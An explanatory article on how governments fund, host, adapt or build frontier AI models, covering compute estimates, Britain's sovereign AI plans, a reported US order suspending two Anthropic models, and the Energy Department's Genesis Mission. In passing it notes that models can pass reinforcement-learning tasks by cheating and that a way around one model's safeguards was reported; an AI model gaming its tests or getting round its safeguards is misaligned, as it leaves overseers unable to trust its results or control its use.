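# Government-funded and national-security development of frontier AI

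## What does it mean for a state to build frontier AI?

Government-funded frontier AI refers to state programmes that acquire the most capable general-purpose AI models or help others make them. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and answer scientific questions, whereas older systems did one fixed job. A handful of private companies made nearly all the leading models for most of the past decade, and they still make most of them. But in about 2023, governments began spending on the models themselves. They license models, have companies tune them for ministries and armed forces, lend out public supercomputers, buy stakes in startups and, in a few cases, employ scientists to train a model from scratch.

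Most of what ministers tend to call building AI isn't building, if the word means adding to the number of organisations that can produce a frontier model. Signing a licence makes a government a customer of an existing builder, whereas having its own scientists train a model adds a builder, though that builder may not be very capable.

### How a large model comes into being

A large AI model is a network of simple processing units, and the numerical strengths of the connections between them are called weights. The largest models whose size is public have around a trillion weights, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Developers don't set these weights by hand, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with expert advisers from more than 30 countries,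 describes how they are set.

Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other material. During pretraining, the model processes this material, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly after each error to improve its performance. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has learned a great deal but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers make it useful by showing it good examples from a particular field, rewarding the answers they want and penalising the ones they don't. This takes less computing power than pretraining but much more human labour. Finally, developers deploy the model by building an interface, adding filters and tools, and letting people use it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions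 of dollars.

Different organisations can carry out these stages. A company can pretrain a model on computers it does not own, and a defence ministry can arrange post-training for a model that a company pretrained years earlier. This may be valuable to the ministry, since Bengio and colleagues find that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs. But the ministry still relies on the company's base model, and if the company stops supplying new ones, the ministry has nothing newer to tune.

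Another shortcut is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It is cheap, and some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples. But it requires an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself surpass the best current models. A state that relies on it can catch up quickly but will still depend on the developers ahead of it.

Once trained, a model is in effect a set of files containing its weights, and whoever holds the files can run it. A developer can keep the files and sell access over the internet, which makes the model closed-weight, or publish them so that anyone can download, run and alter the model, which makes it open-weight. A developer can quickly withdraw online access, but Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall open weights after release, and that users can more easily remove the safeguards from open-weight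 models. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, developers offered 45 through a programming interface, the most common form of release.

### What "frontier" means when the frontier moves

"Frontier model" usually means a model whose capabilities are at or near the best that exist at the time. With 95 notable models in a year, or nearly two a week, a model that leads in spring may look ordinary by autumn. If a public programme needs two years to pass a budget, buy chips and hire people, the frontier will have advanced by the time it finishes.

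*AI Models*, the research group Epoch AI's database of more than 3,500 models, instead counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the top ten by training compute, the total arithmetic used to train it, when it was released. This definition is tidier because it doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark. But compute is an input, so a wasteful project could meet the definition with a mediocre model.

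A lag in months behind the frontier seems to be a more useful measure than a place in a ranking. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that on cybersecurity tasks, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. The same model could be further behind, or closer, on other tasks, so a claim that a model is "near the frontier" always needs to specify a date and a type of task.

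### Five things a state can do

States play five roles in frontier AI. A buyer licenses a finished model. An adapter has a company's model tuned for state use. A host supplies computers, a funder pays others to train a model, and a builder has its own staff train one from scratch. One government can play several of these roles at once, as Britain does. The table shows the usual arrangement for a closed-weight model, though a contract can change almost any entry.

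| Role | Example | Who controls the weights | Who decides on release | Who can switch the system off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | US agencies that license Anthropic's Claude | The company | The company | The company, or its home government by order |
| Adapter | Claude Gov, Anthropic's line for US national-security agencies | Usually the company, even where a copy runs on state machines | The company and the state, by contract | The state for its own copy; the company for anything it serves itself |
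| Host | Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, for the company Cosine | The company that trains | The company, within the terms of access | The company; the host can only stop a training run |
| Funder | Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI fund | The firm that takes the money | The firm, within the terms of the grant or shareholding | The firm |
| Builder | Apertus, from Switzerland's public universities and supercomputing centre | The public institution | The public institution | The public institution, until it publishes the weights |

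The last column gained a real example on 12 June 2026, three days after the American AI company Anthropic launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control order that day barring all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which it considered a minor issue.

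The government that ordered the shutdown had not built the model, and the company that carried it out disagreed with the order. Foreign customers, including governments, had no say. Either the supplier or its government can cut off a foreign buyer's access.

A supplier can also set limits on its own government, which can stop buying or try to punish the supplier but cannot make the model do what the supplier refuses to provide. According to Premium Times' *What is the controversy around Anthropic’s new AI Model?*, Anthropic reportedly resisted pressure earlier in 2026 to widen the military use of its models, particularly for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and lost federal contracts over the dispute. ABP Live's *Claude-Maker Anthropic Suspends Mythos 5, Fable 5 Access for Foreign Nationals* adds that Pete Hegseth, then Defence Secretary, labelled the company a "supply chain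 risk", and that a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of the Pentagon's directive.

Adaptation gives the state more, though sometimes only slightly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable adds layers that block or divert sensitive requests (*USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, on the Estonian technology site am.ee, 2026). Anthropic reserved Mythos, which lacks those restrictions, for vetted government cyber-defenders and research partners. The officials got fewer refusals from a model that Anthropic had trained anyway.

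Buying or adapting a model does not add a builder of frontier AI. If anything, it sends money to existing builders. A state that builds its own model adds one by definition. Whether hosting or funding a company adds a builder depends on what the company would have done without the state. If it would have trained the same model on rented chips, the government has only reduced its costs. If it could not have trained the model at all, the government has helped to create a builder, even though no government employee worked on the code.

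Cosine is a fair test of whether a state can gain an AI builder by hosting a supercomputer. Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, reported that the British firm had signed up BT, HSBC, the arms maker BAE and others to help build a model named Lumen Sovereign, which it would train on Isambard-AI. If Isambard-AI makes the project possible, Britain will have gained a builder through hosting. It is not yet clear whether Cosine will be a frontier builder. The coverage calls Lumen Sovereign a frontier model, but in June 2026 the model was still only planned and had no test scores.

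The British fund typically invests between £1 million and £10 million in a company, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*. Even £10 million (roughly $14 million) would pay for only a small part of a leading system, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An investment of that size may well help a firm grow or attract other investors, but the fund's entire £500 million would pay for very few frontier models.

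### What "sovereign" means

Governments and sellers both use the word "sovereign", but they do not always mean the same thing by it. A sovereign model is one that a country supports to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. This definition leaves open which parts must be domestic. They could include the data centre, the company, the weights, the training data and the chips, but almost no country could claim all of these. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips.

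*Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) summarises a Stanford HAI study's argument that commercial "sovereign" offerings from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often repackage dependence on American technology. The customer gets more control over where the system is located and which courts have jurisdiction, but none over the underlying technology. The events of June 2026 made this risk easy to picture. A server in its own capital gives a country little protection if the company serving the model on it must obey an order from Washington.

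World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) argues that full independence is a bad goal, because building every layer from scratch works less well than choosing which dependencies to manage. That may be right for most countries. But it is a much weaker standard, and it lets a country call itself sovereign in AI without ever training a model. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "sovereign" alone which of the five roles a government has taken on.

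### From public money to private, and partly back

States entered this field before companies did. From the 1960s the research agency of the US Defense Department, now called DARPA, paid for much of the work at the early AI laboratories, including those at MIT and Stanford. For decades most notable systems came from universities that relied on grants. Then models began to need more data, chips and money than a grant would cover. According to the investment firm Bond, which used AI Index data, industry began producing more notable models than academia in 2015. Companies produced 60% of notable models in 2023 and nearly 90% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

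In the 2025 count, which uses Epoch AI's data as of 12 February 2026, industry alone produced 87 notable models (91.6% of the total), industry and academia together produced five, other kinds of organisation two, and academia alone one. OpenAI had 19 of the models, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The United States had 50, China 30, South Korea five, and Britain, France and Canada one each.

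The 91.6% figure shows who employs the people who build notable models but not who paid for the work, so state backing could rise without changing it. Epoch AI sorts models by where their authors work. Under its rule, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), private firms count as industry, universities as academia, and a mixed team as a collaboration if each side supplies at least 30% of the authors. The count has no separate category for governments, and Bond's version of the figures puts government agencies under academia. A company that trained its model on a public supercomputer with public money would still count as industry. "Notable" is also a looser standard than "frontier", since a model can qualify through wide use, historical importance, more than 1,000 citations or a training cost above a million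 dollars.

Stanford HAI found that the US government put about $20.4 billion into AI-related contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. Private investors in the United States put in $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, about fourteen times as much. European governments committed about $3.7 billion in contracts over the same twelve years, including $1.6 billion from Britain. Much of that spending was recent, with 28% of the British money and 40% of the German money coming in 2024. All of these figures include spending on AI other than frontier models, which most AI contracts have nothing to do with.

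Since then the programmes have become more ambitious, at least on paper. More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, by the World Economic Forum's count, though only a handful have backed one with their own computers. Britain has gone further than most. Alongside the Sovereign AI fund, it has committed £2 billion to expanding its computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains with new £500 million startup funding*. It also gives companies in the scheme direct access to Isambard-AI and to Dawn, a supercomputer in Cambridge.

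### The reasons governments give

Governments pursuing sovereign AI most often cite the risk of depending on foreigners. Rachel Reeves, the British chancellor, warned against leaving the technology to countries "whose values may differ from ours". *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's June 2026 announcement of a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, quotes the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, calling AI "the defining currency of economic and hard power". At least as much of the announcement is about jobs and the $50 billion that Britain could earn from a 5% share of the world market in AI chips. Much of sovereign AI is familiar industrial policy, and a government can have excellent reasons to want a chip industry even if that industry doesn't bring it closer to building a frontier model.

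States also build frontier AI for security and military use. Kendall has called AI critical to national security as well as to prosperity, and the hardware plan includes national security among its aims. The US government's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a state may want its own model so that it doesn't need a supplier's permission for particular missions, though officials have not necessarily put it this way. Another reason is scientific research, the declared purpose of the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. This work suits public laboratories, which already own large computers and employ people who know how to use them.

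Fear of losing access is another reason for states to build their own AI. After the June shutdown, am.ee reported, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said that it had affected customers in Britain as well as America and had raised the question of technological sovereignty, and he pointed to the £1.1 billion plan. In India, the software entrepreneur Sridhar Vembu called the shutdown a wake-up call for his country to build its own AI. The worry is reasonable, and the shutdown itself is strong evidence for it.

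Narayan's remedy fits it less well. The government announced the hardware plan on 8 June, four days before the order reached Anthropic, so the shutdown cannot have been the reason for the plan. The largest item in the plan is £750 million for a national supercomputer due in 2030. A ministry that lost its model overnight would get more immediate help from an open-weight model already running on its own computers, if it could accept one that is some months behind.

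## How much computing power does a frontier model take, and which states have it?

A public supercomputer such as the one Britain plans for 2030 can train a frontier model only if it can do enough arithmetic in a reasonable time. Engineers count this arithmetic in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. For any cluster of chips, the sum is simple:

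**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds**

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for one chip. Utilisation is the share of that speed a real run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and some break. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes an average of 40%.

### A thousand chips for ninety days

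At 16-bit precision, 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips have a combined peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 2.25 × 10¹⁵ per chip. Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* lists 36 petaFLOPS (36 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) for a board of eight chips, which is 4.5 × 10¹⁵ per chip. That figure is twice as high because it assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips half the multiplications because the weights are zero. Developers don't normally train large models this way.

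Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. In that time, at 40% utilisation, the 1,000 chips perform 1,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A rule of thumb gives the same quantity from the model's side:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The parameters are essentially the weights, and tokens are the word fragments that developers split their text into. As each token passes through the network, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The correction that follows takes about twice as much work, which brings the total to six operations per weight for each token. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, so only the active parameters count.

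Epoch AI applied this method to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, and got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. Our thousand chips would need about 16 months for such a run. In 90 days, though, they could train a model with 50 billion active parameters on about 23 trillion tokens, which should produce a respectable model.

It would not be a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. If we round GPT-4 down to 2 × 10²⁵, the thousand chips would take about 257 days to match it and over 17 years to match Grok 4. A cluster of 100,000 chips would match Grok 4 in about 64 days.

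Utilisation and run length change these figures a good deal:

| Utilisation and run length | Output of 1,000 B200s (FLOP) | Chips needed to match GPT-4 | Chips needed to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 90 days | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 3,800 | 95,000 |
| 40%, 90 days | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | 2,900 | 71,000 |
| 50%, 90 days | 8.7 × 10²⁴ | 2,300 | 57,000 |
| 40%, 180 days | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 | 36,000 |

Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve the chip counts, because the B200 processes them twice as fast, if utilisation and model quality held up. Training Grok 4 would still take tens of thousands of chips.

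A state with few chips could also run them for longer. Leading developers have lengthened their training runs, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to this. But a team that starts a two-year run commits itself to the chips and methods available at the start, and a rival that starts a year later with better ones may well finish first.

### How solid the estimates are

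Neither reference figure comes from the developer. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's from the probable hardware and training time, and labels the estimate low-precision. For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimated 246 million hours on Nvidia's older H100 chip, at a cost of $490 million, but warns that it relied largely on xAI's often vague public statements. The two Grok figures are also not fully consistent. An H100's 16-bit peak is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 246 million hours would produce 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP only at about 57% utilisation. xAI may have run its chips unusually efficiently or done part of the work in 8 bits, or one of the estimates may be off.

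No public estimate of the compute used for the closed frontier models of 2026 is based on disclosed figures. Epoch AI can sometimes infer compute from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, but it doesn't use this method for "reasoning" models, which do extra computation when they answer. In 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its data still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, probably more because companies keep their compute secret than because no larger run has taken place.

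Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the leaders kept to that pace after Grok 4, the largest runs of mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough to occupy some 360,000 B200s for 90 days. But they may not have kept to it. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, probably because market pressure left no time for more. A state can therefore only estimate how large a cluster it needs to reach the frontier.

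### From Summit to New Carlisle

In 2019, the leading AI supercomputer was the US government's Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which had 27,648 AI chips and cost about $200 million. By March 2025, the leader was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and more than 50 times Summit's performance.

Pilz and colleagues traced this change with a dataset of about 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025. They searched company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and Epoch AI's model database, and included machines with at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. They estimate that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, though it includes about half the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

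The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, about half from adding chips and half from using better ones. Performance grew 2.7-fold a year for the best company machines and 1.9-fold for the best government and university machines. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about eight.

Companies owned less than 40% of the computing performance in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The public share fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the rest belonged to mixed projects, including private projects that got over a quarter of their money from a government. The real public share may be smaller, since governments tend to publish details of their machines and companies often don't. I doubt better coverage would reverse the shift, because it is so large.

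The largest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of Colossus's performance. If it did no other work, it could in theory perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, more than six times the estimated amount used to train GPT-4.

The United States hosted about 75% of the computing performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. The European Union had about a seventeenth as much as the United States, and Britain, Germany and Japan, all traditional supercomputing powers, played marginal roles. China's share had appeared to reach 40% in early 2022, but Pilz and colleagues suspect that this may reflect gaps in their data. These shares count machines by location, regardless of who owns or uses them. The US government can regulate a data centre in Texas, but it needs the owner's agreement or a legal means of compulsion to train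 a model there.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) measures sites by the electrical power their computing hardware can draw. In November 2026, the Amazon and Anthropic site at New Carlisle, Indiana, led with about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of xAI's Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, with 824. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The five largest planned sites are also company projects. The largest of these, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

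According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would rise more than tenfold in the two years that a public programme might take. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that its tracking covers only 26% of the world's capacity, but the researchers looked for the biggest sites first and think it unlikely that they missed many larger ones.

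Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Governments, Chinese companies, xAI and all other owners held the remaining 29%.

### Public budgets and company budgets

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to make capital investments of $720–740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026), nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, 2026). Amazon alone expects to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion (also in Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026).

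The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, or about $2.3 billion a day. Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding its public computing by 2030, which equals a little more than one day of the companies' spending. Its planned £750 million national supercomputer equals about eleven hours. The total the US government put into AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024 equals nine days.

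The comparison is a little unfair to governments because the companies aren't spending all this money on frontier models. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter. Much of the computing power goes to cloud customers, and Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers.

The companies may not be able to keep up this spending. According to a Reuters analysis reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), the capital spending of the same four companies and Oracle came to $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion of cash that their businesses generated. But they show no sign of cutting back yet, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

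A government could train one model without matching any of this. If Grok 4's final run cost $490 million, many governments could afford to rent the chips for a similar run. At the same price per operation, the compute for GPT-4 would cost about $20 million. The price of a single run therefore doesn't explain why a middling state has failed to produce a frontier model.

### What chips don't supply

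The final training run accounts for a small part of a leading developer's spending on computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025. The 2025 figure is roughly eighteen times the estimated cost of Grok 4's training run. Much of this spending goes to experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who calls them essential before a company commits to a long and costly run. A public laboratory that gets chips for one run but none for experiments would have to commit to an untested design.

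xAI has one of the largest computing clusters in the world, and it pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model. Yet Transformer reported that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the other laboratories' improvements in method. A ministry with a new cluster could certainly have the same problem.

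Knowledge of the methods is largely in researchers' heads, and researchers are expensive to hire. Pilz and colleagues note that research staff account for a substantial and growing share of the cost of AI development. A government that pays its scientists on a civil-service scale can buy chips at the market price much more easily than it can pay market salaries.

A training run like Llama's also needs about 15 trillion tokens of data. National archives and broadcasters' recordings can help a model with a country's language and law, but they are unlikely to supply more than a small fraction of that total.

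Post-training needs a different kind of material, called reinforcement-learning environments, in which a model attempts a task and a program scores the result. A simple one might give the model a piece of faulty software and reward it when its repair passes a full set of tests. Skilled people have to write thousands of such tasks and make sure that the model can't pass them by cheating, and a supercomputing centre doesn't come with those people.

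A finished model also needs computers to run on. Processing one token takes about two operations per active parameter. With 50 billion active parameters, the thousand B200s could handle at most about 780 billion tokens a day at 40% utilisation, and serving users tends to keep chips less busy than training does. That is plenty for a civil service, but in a country of 60 million people it comes to 13,000 tokens per person a day, which one session with a coding assistant can easily use up. Even Meta, quoted by Fitzgerald, describes its Muse model as "very compute-intensive to run", and it is counting on efficiency improving more than tenfold within a year.

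A host that lends chips for training has therefore met only one of a would-be builder's needs. South Korea, which lends chips to the firms in its national model contest, at least starts with companies that have engineers of their own.

### Catching up with last year

Latecomers have one great advantage because the same result costs less every year. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per chip in the leading machines rose 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Training methods also improve, so developers can reach a given level of capability with fewer operations. The cost of running a model falls even faster. Epoch AI finds that, for a fixed level of performance, it has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

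Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year (a figure used only for illustration), while the compute used in leading training runs grows fivefold. Last year's leading model then used a fifth of the compute of this year's. With today's methods, a newcomer could match last year's model with a third of that, or one-fifteenth of what this year's leader uses. A state that could never keep up with Amazon could therefore afford a respectable national model.

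Better methods don't close the gap, because the leaders have them too, often before anyone else, and apply them to five times as much compute each year. On these assumptions, the leaders' effective compute, which counts gains in method as if they were extra chips, grows fifteenfold a year. A state that keeps the same thousand chips gains only threefold. To stay even one year behind, it would have to multiply its own compute by five every year, and few public budgets grow that fast.

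Training runs of a given size quickly become common. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and by extrapolation there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. A determined government could train one with about 14,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs running for 90 days, but by 2027 a run of that size will no longer make a model exceptional.

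To reach today's frontier with less compute than the leaders, a state's scientists would need better methods than the leaders have. That could happen, but a finance ministry cannot plan on it. How much lagging behind the frontier matters depends on the use. Last year's model may be good enough for a ministry that wants help drafting letters, but a ministry that must defend its networks against an attacker using this year's model is much worse off.

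## What is the US Energy Department building?

Under a programme called the Genesis Mission, the US Energy Department is connecting its computers, data and instruments so that scientists can use AI with them. Much of the AI comes from companies, and a private company, Arcee AI, is training a large model for the mission. The department has 17 national laboratories, decades of scientific data and some of the world's largest public computers, including El Capitan. These make it better placed than almost any other public body to train a frontier model of its own, but it hasn't set out to build a rival to ChatGPT or Claude.

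### The order of November 2025

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The White House's text of the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), likens it to the Manhattan Project. The central idea is to train "scientific foundation models" on the government's datasets and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A scientific one might learn from protein sequences or simulations of hot plasma instead of web pages. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a series of steps by itself. The order calls for foundation models for specific scientific fields but does not call for a general-purpose frontier model.

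Trump set the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, a timetable:

| Days after the order | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | Propose at least 20 scientific challenges |
| 90 | 22 February 2026 | Identify the available computers, including those of industry partners |
| 120 | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add others securely |
| 240 | 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments |
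| 270 | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a working platform on at least one challenge |
| One year | 24 November 2026 | Report to the president, and again every year |

The department published its 26 challenges in February, including modelling fusion facilities and discovering quantum algorithms, according to *The Week of Feb 16, 2026* (2026), a newsletter of the American Institute of Physics. By November, FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* listed the unveiling of the platform among the first year's results. So the department seems to have kept roughly to the timetable. The final test was easy, though, because the platform had to work for only one challenge, and only if there was money for it.

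The mission's aim has since grown. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the mission's director, now wants to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. In MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, he puts the country's spending on research and development at a trillion dollars a year. His success would be hard to check, because science has no agreed unit of output, and Gil and two laboratory directors declined to judge the mission by any single breakthrough.

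### What the platform does

The order calls the system the American Science and Security Platform. It is supposed to connect supercomputers, secure cloud services, datasets, AI models, simulation software and robotic laboratories. A chemist looking for a new battery material might have an AI agent propose a compound and a supercomputer simulate it. If the simulation looked good, a robotic laboratory could make a sample, and the measurements would improve the next proposal. Each of these steps is already possible somewhere, but the platform would let one scientist run all of them without spending months on permissions and file formats.

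Much of the work is therefore dull, such as preparing data. Gil told FedScoop that making data "AI-ready" takes far more than posting it online for download, and teams have so far brought hundreds of datasets up to standard. The connecting layer, the American Science Cloud, had received $40 million in announced funding by April 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*). Gil also told FedScoop that he has had teams attack the platform with AI to test its defences (*Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*).

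Scientists who win Genesis awards get computing time, agent software and "advanced AI models and software made available through industry partners", according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The department gets those models from companies and pays little or nothing for them. The agreements it signed with 24 companies at the start vary a good deal. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) describes a multi-year partnership in which Anthropic provides AI tools and expertise, a memorandum of understanding with Nvidia, and a non-binding agreement with Oracle.

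The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons for the department, handles the classified work. The order doesn't name the NNSA but mentions national security sites and classified data. Jamison describes the agency's share as classified AI development, data management and advanced model capabilities, which could cover anything from tuning a company's model on weapons data to training one from scratch. The NNSA is also adding computing capacity. In July 2026 it selected the contractor Amentum for an AI data centre and energy project at its Savannah River Site, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). The unclassified projects are much easier to follow but may not be a good guide to what the weapons laboratories are doing.

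### Four new machines

The department is adding four computers for AI at two of its laboratories. The chips and partners below are the ones the laboratories and companies announced in October 2025.

| Machine | Laboratory | Chips | Partners and financing | Announced timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | Argonne, Illinois | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Public-private partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | 2026 |
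| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | As for Equinox | None given |
| Lux | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | AMD MI355X | AMD, HPE and Oracle, within a $1 billion public-private partnership | 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | AMD and HPE, within the same partnership | Delivery in 2028 |

In February 2026, Gil said that two supercomputers, presumably Lux and Equinox, would start up at the laboratories within months. That plan doesn't establish that either machine is now running.

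It is less clear who owns the machines than who hosts them. When the department announced the two AMD systems, an official said that the companies would supply the capital and the machines, the department would host the machines, and the two sides would share the computing power. The White House's 2027 budget request fits such an arrangement. Zhang reports that it sought $1.2 billion in connection with Lux, Equinox and Solstice, for running costs, improvements to the laboratories' infrastructure and some work on quantum computing. She doesn't list buying chips among the uses.

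If its chips perform like the B200, Solstice would give a public laboratory enough hardware for a frontier training run by the standards of mid-2025. It could match Grok 4's estimated training compute in about 64 days. Equinox would need nearly two years for that, though it could match GPT-4's in under a month. Solstice would have to run for about 320 days to reach the 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the largest runs of mid-2026 may have used.

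It would also have to do nothing else in that time. A company can devote a whole cluster to one model, but a national laboratory has to share its machines among fusion physicists, chemists and everyone else with an approved project. The department would have to turn many of them away for most of a year, and the order gives it no reason to do so.

### How Arcee is to build Genesis-Science-1

On 23 July 2026, the department and Arcee announced Genesis-Science-1 (GS1), an open-weight model for scientific computing. According to the announcement (Arcee AI, 2026), Arcee does nearly all of the building. It secures the computers, curates the training data, handles pretraining and post-training, writes the software the model runs in, and manages evaluation and release. Laboratory scientists supply reviewed material, define typical research tasks, design evaluations and check the results. Their material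 may include experimental measurements, research software and logs of old supercomputer runs.

Post-training is the more unusual part. It uses training "workbenches" that reproduce the conditions of scientific computing, which seldom begins with a clearly defined question. A researcher may inherit an old program in Fortran, a 1950s language that many simulations still use, along with a half-finished set of simulations and contradictory logs. She has to work out which result to trust and what to run next. A workbench contains the code, data, tools and documentation, as well as the partial results and failures, and the model has to make progress using the same command lines and job schedulers the researcher would use.

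A workbench is a demanding kind of reinforcement-learning environment. The laboratories can contribute records of real projects that went wrong and staff who know how those projects should have gone, both of which most AI companies lack. The first workbenches deal with modernising code, analysing experiments, managing simulations, materials science and energy systems.

Scoring the model's scientific work is harder than scoring ordinary programming. Contributors to GS1 may supply automatic tests, but a program can't easily tell whether a set of simulations supports the model's conclusion. Arcee therefore plans to have scientific experts judge whether a result is sound and whether the evidence is complete enough for someone else to reproduce it. To succeed, the model must carry a project from plan to report, change course when the evidence changes, recover when a tool fails and leave a record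 that another researcher can inspect. Expert judgment should give better feedback on such tasks than an automatic score, but experts can mark far fewer attempts.

### Controls on what the model may do

GS1 will work inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment where mistakes can't spread to other systems. It can use only approved tools and won't get blanket access to the department's systems. The surrounding software saves its progress, manages retries and records each prompt, tool call, code change and dataset. People must approve decisions that involve safety, security, publication or the use of resources, so a scientist would presumably have to agree before the model started a large simulation on a shared supercomputer.

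These precautions are sensible, but they are part of the software around the model. Arcee plans to release the weights, a technical report and some public workbenches and demonstrations. Once the weights are released, anyone who downloads them can run the model without a sandbox or approvals. Arcee acknowledges this and says each institution must design and enforce its own controls.

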